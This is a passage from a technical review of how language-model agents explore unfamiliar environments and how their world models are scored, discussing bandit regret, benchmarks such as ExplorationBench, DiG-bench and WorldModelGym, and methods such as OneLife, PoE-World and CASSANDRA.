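Testing the blicket machine costs an agent only a step. In a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, it also costs reward. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, with unknown chances of paying out, and sees only the result of the one it chose. *DORA Explorer* (2026) gives the usual measure of performance, regret:

R_T = Tμ* − E[ μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T) ]

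Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm, and μ(a_t) is the average payout of the arm chosen in round t. Regret is the reward an agent loses, on average, by not choosing the best arm every round. The most informative choice is not always the best one, because learning more about a clearly inferior arm loses reward without improving later choices. Researchers therefore compare agents with two standard algorithms instead of with G(x). UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payout so far and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is tried more. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average payout for each arm from its current probability distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw.

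Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the harder version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. Over 100 rounds, an agent that chooses at random has an average regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best button) of 16, and one that settles on a wrong button immediately has a regret of about 20. Even a good algorithm spends many of those rounds exploring, and luck alone changes the total reward by about 5, so 10 or 20 runs per setup were too few to reliably separate good strategies from bad ones by reward.

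Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead counted the runs in which an agent stopped choosing the best button for good. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, usually after trying that button only a few times. Other setups failed because they pressed all the buttons about equally often until the end. The only setup that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a table of each button's average payout. The same setup failed without the table.

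*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports the same early commitment. In its experiment, an agent delegated 50 tasks in a row, each to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, UCB mostly settled on the better one. The language models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the tasks, and in many runs it was the worse one. A model that commits this early gets plenty of data about its choice and almost none about the alternative, so more rounds don't help.

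The table of averages suggests that GPT-4 struggled partly because it had trouble using a long history. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) offers similar evidence. The models it tested explored well in simple settings, but in Alchemy, a game played over several trials, they improved between trials only when prompted to summarise what they had learned. The newer models in Learn2Play Bench didn't depend on summaries, and on average they improved most with complete records. Results from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to how current models explore.

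### Does it matter who designs the experiments?

A bandit has a handful of unknown numbers and a blicket machine has one unknown rule, but *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has two systems with dozens of rules each. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden changes, and AlienLogic is a formal proof system with 24. Both come with a manual that is wrong wherever a rule has changed. For example, AlienCode silently applies a bitwise XOR with 27 to whole numbers, so a command to print 100 prints 127. A model that relies on the manual, or on its knowledge of ordinary programming, will make mistakes.

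Each system reads the manual and some worked examples, then has four rounds to submit programs or proofs and see the results. After every round, it answers 70 new problems without access to the environment. An interpreter or proof checker grades the answers.

Before exploring, no system solved more than 15.7% of the AlienCode problems. After four rounds of exploring, the best run of Claude Opus 5 solved 89.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.1%. When the systems got extra turns to think but no results from the environment, all ten scored between 0.5% and 11.0%. The AlienCode scores therefore depend on evidence gathered during the test. This can't be assumed for every benchmark, because models trained on most published text may already know the answers.

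Zhang and colleagues also varied who chose the tests:

- Systems that chose their own reached a median of 67.4% in AlienCode.
- Systems that worked through the tests from their own best run again, without choosing, reached 41.2%.
- Systems that received a fixed sequence of randomly generated tests reached 5.7%.

They conclude that exploration works best when a system designs its own experiments. However, the 67.4% uses the best of each system's three runs, while the other two figures use one run per system, and scores vary widely between runs. Kimi K3's three runs ended between 5.7% and 79.0%. Hy4 preview worked through the same set of tests three times and scored 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. Averaging each system's three runs instead of taking the best lowers the median for self-chosen tests from 67.4% to 43.0%, hardly more than the 41.2% for replayed tests. Choosing tests may still help somewhat,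 because the replays had an advantage in using tests from the best run. A fair experiment would replay every run and compare the averages.

In AlienLogic, replayed tests beat fixed ones by a median of 22.1 points, while choosing one's own tests brought no advantage over replaying them. Both figures come from single runs, so the difference between replayed and fixed tests is much more convincing than the finding on choosing tests. The content of the tests clearly matters, but the benefit of choosing them oneself is uncertain.

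One of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs shows how useful a single test can be. Two of AlienCode's hidden changes shift the positions at which commands read items from a list, and 51 of the 70 problems involve at least one of these changes. In the first round, Sol submitted a program that read a list at several positions, and none of the values it returned matched the manual's description. By the end of that round, Sol could state 28 of the 31 rules correctly, and its score had risen from 11.0% to 81.9%.

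Finding the rules through good tests is only part of the task. When a system could correctly state every rule that an AlienCode problem required, it still solved the problem only 73.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.5% when it received the full list of rules at the start, well below its best run of 88.1%, so experimenting seems to give practice in using the rules as well as knowledge of them. On AlienLogic, by contrast, systems that received the rules scored 96% to 100%, and no system that had to find them scored above 81.0%.

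### DiG-bench: hidden rules and hidden goals

The manual in ExplorationBench indicates what kind of thing to look for, because it describes the system that the designers altered. In *DiG-bench*, short for "Discovery in Games", players have to find out both how a game works and what they are supposed to achieve. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 text games for it by hand, published 21 and keep the rest private.

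The player sees a short string of characters, often a single line. Most games offer fewer than ten actions, each a single key. Games have between 1 and 16 levels, each with a step limit, and players lose a life when they run out of steps. The rules are varied and often odd. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, Knaves start telling the truth once Knights outnumber them.

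Many games have a creative mode, a sandbox with the same or similar rules, where steps don't count towards the level's limit. The sandbox usually starts from a different position, so a player can't work out a solution there and copy it in the level.

Battleday and colleagues describe how this works in a game called P-21. The player has learned to build a bridge across a barrier, but on level 3 the barrier is three characters wide and the bridge is too short. By experimenting in creative mode, the player learns that standing on a "~" triples the bridge's length. Back in the main game the player can no longer win the level, so they let the remaining steps run out, lose a life and start the level again. This time they carry the "~" to the barrier and cross.

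#### Who wins the games

Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of the eight models that played all of them. Qwen 3.6 27B won the fewest, with one. Together, the eight models won 57 different games, including 9 of the 20 in the two hardest of the seven tiers.

Every game had at least one player who won it on a first attempt, which shows that the games are solvable but doesn't measure average human performance. Battleday and colleagues recruited players through academics and puzzle communities, among others, and some kept at a single game for over an hour. The paper doesn't compare an individual's results with a model's. Since the human figure counts a game as won if anyone won it, the most comparable model figure is the combined 57, not Opus 5's 50. Most models also had only one run per game.

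More elaborate harnesses didn't help on DiG-bench. On the two hardest tiers, Kimi K3 did no better in its maker's coding agent than in the basic harness, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro in PRO-LONG. Opus 5 gained nothing from Prime Agent, which had scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The harness made an enormous difference on ARC-AGI-3, which may be because the standard harness there doesn't keep each model's private reasoning from turn to turn. DiG-bench's basic harness already does this wherever the provider allows it.

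#### What happens when the model knows the rules

Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy. Its wins rose from 18 to 69. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using creative mode.

Once Gemini was told the rules and the goal, it could plan and keep track of the state well enough to win nearly every game. This is unusually clear evidence that its difficulty lay in working out the rules, the goal, or both. The experiment doesn't show which, because the description contained both. It also doesn't show whether Gemini failed to run the right tests or ran them and misread the results. To find out, one could give Gemini the history of a game that a person won, stopping before the winning moves, as GX-Chen and colleagues did with their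 ideal agent's history.

#### Why steps carry no penalty

DiG-bench gives full credit for any win within its limits, however many steps it took. Battleday and colleagues wanted to test whether players set up informative situations that lie off the path to the goal, and a penalty on steps discourages that. In the winning play in P-21, the player detours into the sandbox and deliberately loses a life. Extra actions like these would lower the score for a level in ARC-AGI-3. Liu and colleagues suspect that training also discourages this kind of exploration, since developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible.

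DiG-bench's score leaves out efficiency, so a player who found the decisive experiment straight away can score the same as one who tried everything. Battleday and colleagues reported step counts separately. On levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, people took an average of 49 steps and Gemini took 46, a difference well within what chance could produce.

This result complicates the view that language models explore wastefully, which is based largely on older models and on action counts in ARC-AGI-3. If Gemini generally tried things at random until something worked, it should have needed many more steps than people. It seems to explore about as efficiently as people when it succeeds, but to miss some discoveries altogether. However, the comparison excludes every level that Gemini failed, where one would expect wasted steps. Step counts on the shared levels also vary so much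 (the standard deviations are 63 for Gemini and 78 for people) that the comparison could miss a moderate difference.

In a second comparison, Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of ARC-AGI-3's public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, although the medians were almost equal, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people. They conclude that part of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from having to perceive the grid. That is plausible, but the format was not the only thing that changed. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and had no exact equivalent in text, and Gemini also kept its reasoning between turns in the text version. The result does show that a poor action count on a grid doesn't necessarily mean the agent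 chose poor experiments.

### Taking the experiments away

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removes deliberate experiments from an agent that otherwise stays the same, which none of the earlier comparisons does. The agent stores its world model as a list of testable claims of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows". The language model proposes a claim when an outcome differs from what it predicted, or when missing information would affect its next decision. The agent can use a claim in planning only after independent tests in different episodes have supported it.

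Evidence for a claim can come from ordinary play or from an experiment. An experiment uses up steps, so the system runs one only if the result could change a decision and no confirmed rule already answers the question. Before the experiment, the system specifies which outcome would support the claim and which would count against it.

Wang and colleagues tested the system, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its language model, in a two-room grid world called MiniGrid. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box. The red key matches the door but never opens it, and the key that does work changes without notice halfway through a series of 40 episodes. A second trap depends on the version of the task. In one, the agent can lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In another, the working key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it with empty hands.

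The full system succeeded in 79.2% of 240 episodes. Without experiments, it succeeded in one episode (0.4%), the same as when it had no learned rules. The model predicts that the red key will work and that an open door will stay harmless, so ordinary play almost never produces the evidence that would correct those predictions.

The fall from 79% to almost nothing probably overstates how useful the information from experiments is. Experiments in MiniGrid also move the agent closer to the box, because testing a key means picking it up and trying the door. In another set of episodes, Wang and colleagues let the system experiment and confirm rules but never act on a plan built from them. It still succeeded 57.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the full system. Requiring independent confirmation also adds to the fall, since an agent that can't experiment may never be allowed to use a correct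 claim. Removing only that requirement made little difference (68.3%), but Wang and colleagues list no variant that removes both the requirement and the experiments.

Experiments also aren't always necessary. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the system ran none, yet its learned rules raised Haiku's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4%. Ordinary failures were informative enough there. For example, an agent that tries to cool a mug while standing far from the fridge learns that this doesn't work.

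Reactor Lab, at the other extreme, is a simulated science task in which the agent must work out a numerical law relating a property of crystals to a reactor's setting. With GPT-5.4 as its model, the system completed 10 of 12 standard instances and 7 of 12 harder ones, while three other agents completed none. The law's coefficients have to be measured in each instance. When Wang and colleagues gave the system a law learned from other instances and did not let it experiment, it named the right variable but never the right coefficients, and completed none of the ten instances they tried.

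*Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTExplore, a less direct method for improving exploration that pairs an actor with a second model, the thinker. Every six steps, the thinker reads the whole history, suggests what hidden rule might explain recent failures and writes a new plan. Chen and colleagues trained a thinker with 7 billion parameters and tested it on five kinds of text task, scored from 0 to 100 by progress towards the goal. The average score rose from 27.8 to 46.7 with LLaMA3-8B as the actor, and from 40.9 to 54.3 with Qwen2.5-7B.

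Most of that gain came from the two environments in which the thinker had trained, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. LLaMA's score rose by more than 30 points in each. The thinker may have learned the hidden rules of those environments in training and passed them on, rather than discovering them during the test. The other three environments are better evidence, and the gains there were smaller, averaging about 9 points for LLaMA and 6 for Qwen. On planning puzzles called PDDL, Qwen's score fell from 25.4 to 20.9.

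Chen and colleagues report that the thinker made LLaMA's actions more varied, which they take as direct evidence of better exploration. They measure variety as the number of different actions divided by the total. This ratio would detect an agent stuck in a loop, a common problem with small models, but it is a poor measure of whether the actions were informative. An agent that tries all four settings of the two switches gets a perfect score for variety, although it could not have learned anything from two of those tests.

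## Scoring a world model when outcomes are random

In a deterministic game, a single wrong prediction shows that a world model contains an error. When outcomes are random, even a perfect model will often predict the wrong outcome, and a poor model can be right more often than a perfect one. Benchmarks therefore need another way to score predictions, and agents need more evidence for each rule they learn.

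### Why counting correct predictions fails

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, by Li and colleagues, describes exact match as the main measure for a single prediction. Exact match checks whether each predicted attribute of the next state equals the real one.

Suppose a creature moves left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A model that always predicts left matches 70% of its moves. A model that samples its predictions from the true probabilities matches 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Exact match therefore gives the higher score to the model that treats a move to the right as impossible. An agent planning with that model might stand just to the creature's right and expect to be safe. If the better model always predicted the most likely outcome instead of sampling, it would also match 70%, so exact match would not distinguish the two models.

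It is better to score the probability that the model gave to whatever happened. Over T predictions, the logarithmic score is

LS = −(1/T) × [log₂ p(y₁) + … + log₂ p(y_T)]

where p(y_t) is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome at step t. The Brier score instead adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and everything else as 0. For both, lower is better. The table shows the average results for four models of the creature.

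| Predicted chance of left | Exact matches (sampling) | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | infinite | 0.60 |
| 99% | 70% | 2.00 bits | 0.59 |
| 70% (true) | 58% | 0.88 bits | 0.42 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |

The true model still loses 0.88 bits per move, because that much of the uncertainty is aleatoric, but every other prediction loses more on average. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls a score with this property, such as the logarithmic score, "strictly proper". The model that gives left a 99% probability does worse than one that has no information about the creature and gives it 50%. If a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, its logarithmic loss is infinite and later predictions can't offset it, so most systems reserve a little probability for every outcome.

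A weaker requirement is calibration, meaning that events the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still miss a rule. Suppose the creature moves left 90% of the time when the player is on its left and 50% of the time otherwise, and both situations are equally common. A model that always predicts a 70% chance of moving left is calibrated and has an average log loss of 0.88 bits per move. A model that uses the player's position to predict 90% or 50% is also calibrated, but its average loss is 0.73 bits.

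Proper scores also need enough test data. The true model's advantage over the 50% model is only 0.12 bits per move, so it takes about 36 moves on average to favour the true model by 20 to 1. Against the 99% model, about four moves are enough. The agent also has to supply probabilities. If its notes contain only "moves left", evaluators must ask it how sure it is before they can score them this way.

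### What noise costs the learner

Noise slows down learning as well. In the noisy lamp example, suppose the lamp lights with probability 0.8 when the switches satisfy the rule, and the agent knows this figure. Turning on only A satisfies two of the four rules, so the lamp lights with probability ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. The expected information gain is the uncertainty about the lamp minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the rule:

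G = H(0.4) − ½ × H(0.8) = 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits

Here H(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. Without noise, the same test gives 1 bit.

How much the agent really learns depends on what happens. A lit lamp proves that A works by itself, but a dark lamp may just be bad luck. If the lamp works with probability p, then after n dark results in a row the probability that A does not work by itself is

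1 / (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ)

With p = 0.8, this is 83% after one dark result and 96% after two. With p = 0.3, it is 59% after one, and the agent needs nine dark results to get above 95%. An agent that rules out A after a single dark result is therefore wrong one time in six at p = 0.8 and about two times in five at p = 0.3.

To find the whole rule, the agent could test each switch separately until the lamp lights or it has seen enough dark results to be 95% sure. This takes an average of 3.2 tests at p = 0.8 and 12.2 at p = 0.3, compared with two without noise. Even if each switch fails twice at p = 0.8, the probability that the lamp needs both is only 92%. An interaction budget that is more than large enough in a deterministic environment can therefore be far too small in a noisy one.

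The problem is harder for an agent that doesn't know p, because it can't tell how much evidence a dark lamp provides. Turning on both switches then becomes useful, because it shows how often the lamp fails. An agent that chooses each test only for the information it immediately gives about the rule would never turn on both switches, because that test gives none.

### Programs that allow for chance

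Some harnesses, such as Schema, correct a code world model wherever it contradicts the recorded history. When outcomes are random, this leads to endless corrections. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking against the history can reject a law that does the same computation as the game, only because the two drew different random numbers.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, addressed this by building a world model from hundreds of small programs. A language model reads short stretches of recorded play and writes the programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". The programs themselves are deterministic. The system turns each one's output into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else, and it treats any attribute the program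 leaves out as equally likely to take any value. It then multiplies the distributions together:

p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × … × p_m^θ_m

The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results so they add up to 1. Each weight θ controls how much a program affects the prediction. Suppose the only program for the creature gives it a 90% chance of moving left, or odds of 9 to 1. With a weight of 1, the model also predicts 90%. With a weight of 0.39, the odds shrink to 9^0.39, or about 2.36 to 1, so the model predicts about 70%, which is the true probability. With a weight of 0, the program has no influence. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic score. It then deletes programs with very low weights.

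This approach needs little data. PoE-World's agent started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and played at most 3,000 steps. It then lost at Pong by an average of 12.3 points. A standard model-free method still lost by the maximum of 21 points after 100,000 steps, and needed over a million steps to overtake PoE-World's agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a much harder game, PoE-World's agent was the only one to collect the first key. However, it received a list of objects instead of the screen, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the object detector by hand for each game.

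They also found two ways prediction accuracy can mislead. In Pong, all the methods they compared predicted frames from random play about equally well. A random player rarely hits the ball, so those frames hardly test whether a method has learned the rules for hitting it. In Montezuma's Revenge, they added constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Accuracy rose only from 30% to 31%, but the agent collected the key in five of nine tries instead of two. In a redesigned version of the game, successes rose from two to four of nine while accuracy stayed at 43%. Nine tries are too few to be sure of either improvement, but a few impossible scenes could plausibly ruin a long plan without much affecting average accuracy.

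### OneLife: one episode in a dangerous world

Khan and colleagues' system, OneLife, extends this idea to a more complicated game. Crafter is a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies and skeletons, which move partly at random. Khan and colleagues rebuilt it as Crafter-OO, which gives the learner the complete state as structured text. OneLife works as follows:

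1. A language model plays one episode without rewards, trying to discover as many rules as it can. It survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random play.
2. The software compares the state before and after every step. For each change, a language model writes one or more laws. A law is a short program with a precondition, which decides when it applies, and an effect, which predicts new values for a few attributes. For example, one law applies when the player uses the "do" action on stone while carrying a pickaxe, and it adds one stone to the player's inventory.
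3. The system fits a weight for each law using the recorded episode.
4. To predict a next state, it combines the laws whose preconditions hold.

For an attribute o, such as a zombie's horizontal position, the probability of the value v is

p(o = v | s, a) ∝ product of φ_i(v | s, a)^θ_i over the active laws i that predict o

where φ_i is the probability that law i gives to v in state s after action a. The probability of the whole next state is the product of these probabilities over all attributes.

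Laws can contradict each other. One law for skeletons predicts that they stay where they are, and another predicts that they are equally likely to stay or move one cell either way. The weights determine how much each law counts.

Like PoE-World, OneLife chooses the weights that minimise the logarithmic score on the recorded steps, but each step affects only the weights of laws that made a prediction about it. If the player moves right while a zombie moves left, OneLife adjusts the weights of the laws for player and zombie movement but not those of the inventory laws.

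Khan and colleagues argue that PoE-World becomes noisy in a complex game because every program contributes to the prediction for every attribute, even when it has no information about that attribute and predicts a uniform distribution. This explanation seems incomplete, because a uniform distribution multiplies every value's probability by the same number, which cancels out when the system rescales the results.

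### Comparing the true outcome with impossible ones

Khan and colleagues tested the learned models in two ways. The first, state fidelity, measures how close a predicted state is to the real one. The model samples a next state, and a program counts the edits needed to turn it into the state that occurred. If the model predicts 8 health points instead of 9 and gets everything else right, that counts as one edit.

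State ranking tests whether the model can tell the true next state from impossible ones. A program creates the impossible states by breaking a rule, for instance by teleporting a zombie or producing a sword when the player tried to make a pickaxe. The model gives a probability to each of 7 to 11 candidates, including the true one. The mean reciprocal rank over N steps is

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + … + 1/r_N)

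where r_i is the rank of the true state at step i. If the true state comes first, second and fourth in three steps, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

State fidelity has the same fault as exact match, because a perfect model of a zombie will often sample a different move from the one the zombie made. State ranking avoids this fault. A perfect model always scores 1, since even an unlikely outcome is more probable than an impossible one. But ranking doesn't check the probabilities, so a model that gives the zombie a 1% chance of moving left would still rank that move above teleportation. A complete test would use both state ranking and a proper score.

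*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses the real results of other actions as the wrong answers, instead of impossible states. The world model describes the web page it expects, and a judge uses only that description to choose between the actual result and the result of another action. To pass, the model has to predict what this particular action does, not just describe a realistic page.

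The table shows Khan and colleagues' results, averaged over ten trials.

| Method | True state ranked first | MRR | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| PoE-World's way of fitting weights | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

WorldCoder's results show why one measure isn't enough. In WorldCoder, a language model writes one deterministic program and repairs it when it contradicts an observation. Its predicted states need far fewer edits to match the true states than the random model's do, but it is worse at ranking states. Fitting the weights in OneLife improved the ranking but made the predicted states slightly less accurate.

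OneLife had a higher MRR than PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios, each of which tests one mechanic, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win 16 or more scenarios about one time in eleven, so the difference in average MRR is better evidence. The comparison also covers only part of PoE-World, because its original program writers work only for Atari. Khan and colleagues gave it OneLife's explorer and laws instead, which they note makes it a stronger competitor.

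OneLife ranked the true state first in 18.7% of steps. In the rest, it rated at least one impossible state as more likely than what really happened. This doesn't support Khan and colleagues' conclusion that OneLife has learned an accurate understanding of the game's laws. With 7 to 11 candidate states, guessing would pick the true one 9% to 14% of the time, so PoE-World's 10.8% is no better than chance.

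The way the test creates impossible states may have lowered these scores. The paper's text describes them as altered versions of the true next state, but its published code alters the current state. If the test was run as the code shows, the zombies in the impossible states are where they were before the step, and a model that underestimates how much zombies move could rank those states above the true one.

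#### Choosing between two plans

Khan and colleagues also checked whether OneLife's model is good enough to compare plans. They wrote two plans for each of three tasks, ran them ten times in the model and in the real game, and checked whether the same plan did better in both.

| Task | Better plan: real reward | In the model | Worse plan: real reward | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight zombies (make a sword first, or fight at once) | 2.0 | 2.03 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
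| Mine stone (make a pickaxe first, or mine at once) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Make swords (reuse one table, or place a new one each time) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model ranked the right plan first every time, which guessing would do one time in eight. Some of these plans take more than 30 steps, so the exact results for stone and swords are impressive, though they depend mostly on fixed recipes. In the zombie fight, where chance matters most, making a sword first doubled the real reward but raised the model's predicted reward by only 22%. A slightly worse model, or two plans closer in value, could have reversed the ranking.

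#### What one episode leaves out

OneLife learns from very little play, but it starts with a lot of help. It receives every relevant fact about the game as readable text. The explorer has instructions to expect hostile creatures, resources and crafting, and it can infer which tools exist from the names of the actions. The language model that writes the laws may also add some without evidence, such as other crafting recipes that seem likely. It could have learned these recipes in training, since Crafter has been public for years. Khan and colleagues report that the explorer often failed to discover what advanced tools require, so success on those recipes may depend little on what happened in the episode. Renaming the materials and changing the recipes would help distinguish what the system learned during the episode from what it had learned in training.

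### When random outcomes depend on each other

OneLife also assumes that the attributes vary independently once the state and action are known. Suppose a zombie steps either left or up, with equal probability. Its horizontal position changes half the time, and so does its vertical position. A model that treats the two as independent gives a probability of a quarter each to a diagonal step and to standing still, although neither can happen. The model's predictions for each position are perfect when scored separately, so the error shows up only in a score for the whole state, where the true model has a loss of 1 bit per step and the independent model has a loss of 2.

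*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such dependencies matter for planning in business simulations. In its world model, a language model writes code for the deterministic effects, such as the cost of a new ride, and corrects it using recorded data. For the random variables, the system searches for a graph of which ones influence which. The graph should fit the data, have few connections and be plausible according to a language model given a description of the environment. Small neural networks then learn the distribution of each variable given those that influence it.

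The first simulation is a coffee shop that the agent runs for 50 days. The second is a theme park, where the main challenge is to model how guests behave and the measure of success is how often the agent avoids bankruptcy. Lymperopoulos and colleagues replaced the learned graph with simpler alternatives and let a planner use each version. The prediction errors in the table are root mean square errors, averaged over rescaled variables for the theme park.

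| Random part of the model | Coffee shop: final budget | Error in customer numbers | Theme park: survived 50 days | Error in random variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned graph | 9,951 | 32.6 | 95% | 0.248 |
| Independent variables | 4,853 | 37.0 | 29% | 0.254 |
| Variables chained in random order | 988 | 30.3 | 47% | 0.249 |
| Graph learned without the language model's advice | 1,670 | 31.3 | not listed | not listed |

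In the theme park, the three versions have almost identical errors but very different survival rates. In the coffee shop, the version that predicted customer numbers best earned the least. The agent that used independent variables sometimes went bankrupt. Lymperopoulos and colleagues explain that it planned badly because its model missed how customer satisfaction affects the number of guests and the shop's cleanliness.

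These results are strong evidence against judging a world model by its average error on each variable, but other prediction scores may still be useful for choosing a model. CASSANDRA uses the probability of the recorded data to choose its graph, and a logarithmic score for all variables together might have distinguished the versions before any planning.

Smolyanskiy (2026) found a similar problem within a single training run. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a model's prediction errors kept shrinking long after the results of planning with it had collapsed.

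CASSANDRA is less relevant to learning from little experience. It was trained on 90 recorded runs of the coffee shop and 84 of the theme park, and the theme park runs came from a planner that could consult the real simulator. The system must also be told in advance which variables are random. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find that out, which is difficult because an effect with a hidden cause looks like a random one.

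### Resetting the model to reality

Another way to test a world model is to let an agent rely on it and see how much worse the agent does. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, originally did this with a fixed policy that was already good at the task. The policy first played normally and earned an average reward R₁. It then played again and earned R₂, this time seeing the world model's predicted images instead of the real ones, while its actions still took effect in the real environment. The model's score was the retention R₂/R₁. Because the policy never trained inside the model, it couldn't have learned to avoid the situations the model got wrong.

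Randomness is a serious problem for this test because the model can predict a possible future that isn't the one that occurs. For the creature that moves left 70% of the time, a perfect model that samples its moves has only a 7% chance of matching five in a row. After the first mismatch, the policy may be reacting to a creature that is somewhere else.

Reka therefore gives the model real observations at fixed intervals so it can correct its internal state, and records how much closer to reality each correction brings it. Between corrections, the policy still sees only predictions. Reka's description covers 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot manipulation tasks, but doesn't include the interval length or any model scores. The length matters a great deal because a model barely has to predict anything when the interval is very short, while over a long interval luck can affect the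 score more than the model's quality does.

Resetting also doesn't remove the bias towards overconfident models. A model that always predicts left has a 17% chance of matching five moves in a row, more than twice the perfect model's chance, so the policy might do better with it. One remedy would be to run the same test with a copy of the real environment that uses different random numbers. The copy's retention would show what a perfect model can achieve, and Reka could score other models relative to that.

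A later description of Reka's *WorldModelGym*, updated in July 2026, uses a different test and doesn't mention resets. The model receives a short history and five sequences of actions, one of them random. It predicts the total reward of each, and the benchmark picks the sequence with the highest prediction. The score is the normalised regret:

regret = (best real reward − real reward of the chosen sequence) / (best real reward − real reward of the random sequence)

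In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and, for the random sequence, 33. Picking the best sequence gives a regret of 0, picking the second best gives (620 − 272)/(620 − 33) = 0.59, and picking the random sequence gives 1. Choosing blindly among the five gives 0.58 on average, so a regret well below 1 isn't necessarily evidence of a useful model.

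This test doesn't compare images or states, and a model can pass it without predicting every random event, as long as it ranks the sequences correctly by reward. But in a random environment, the same sequence can earn different rewards on different runs. If the benchmark ran each sequence only once, a model could choose the one that is best on average and lose points because that run was unlucky. Averaging many real runs of each sequence would fix this, but would take more time in the real environment.

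## Noise, hidden state and rules that change

Suppose the noisy lamp has lit four times out of five throughout the agent's tests, and now it stays dark. This may be an ordinary failure, in which case the agent should keep its model and try again. A loose wire that the agent can't see may be cutting the current from time to time, in which case the agent should find out when the failures happen. Or the rule may have changed, so that part of the agent's record no longer applies. The agent learns nothing in a noisy environment if it drops its model after every failure, and it keeps using outdated rules if it attributes every failure to chance.

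### Bad luck or a new rule?

Say the lamp has been lighting with probability 0.8, and the agent gives a 1% chance to the idea that the rule has just changed so that its switch setting never lights the lamp. After n dark results in a row, the probability of a change is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Dark results in a row | Probability that the rule has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
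| 4 | 86% |

After the lamp has stayed dark in three tests, the rule is only slightly more likely to have changed than not, so it makes sense to test a fourth time. If the lamp lights, the rule can't have changed in this way.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the agent starts with a 0.1% chance of a change, three dark results raise it to only 11%. If the new rule would still light the lamp 40% of the time, three dark results raise the original 1% to 21%, and a lit lamp no longer rules out a change. An agent that declares a change after any three dark results in a row has a 47% chance of wrongly doing so at least once in 100 tests of an unchanged lamp.

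The calculation also leaves out the loose wire, which could produce the same run of dark results. Repeating the test immediately may not distinguish a loose wire from a new rule, so it would be better to test again later, when the wire may have reconnected, or to try a different setting.

Every repeated test takes the place of a new one, and the best balance between the two depends on more than the noise. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) simulated searches for the best candidate using noisy measurements. On an artificial grid, with the noise of a real laboratory test, one repeat per round worked best. On two sets of protein data, repeating helped only when the noise was about four and eight times as high, respectively. The ten best candidates on the grid spanned only 0.32 standard deviations of the noise, so a single measurement could hardly rank them. In the two protein datasets, they spanned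 2.95 and 6.80 standard deviations, respectively.

Benchmark designers can avoid the ambiguity. In AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues counted a change only once something impossible under the old rules had happened. Outside a benchmark, a changed rule may only change how often familiar outcomes occur.

### Five types of uncertainty in Atari games

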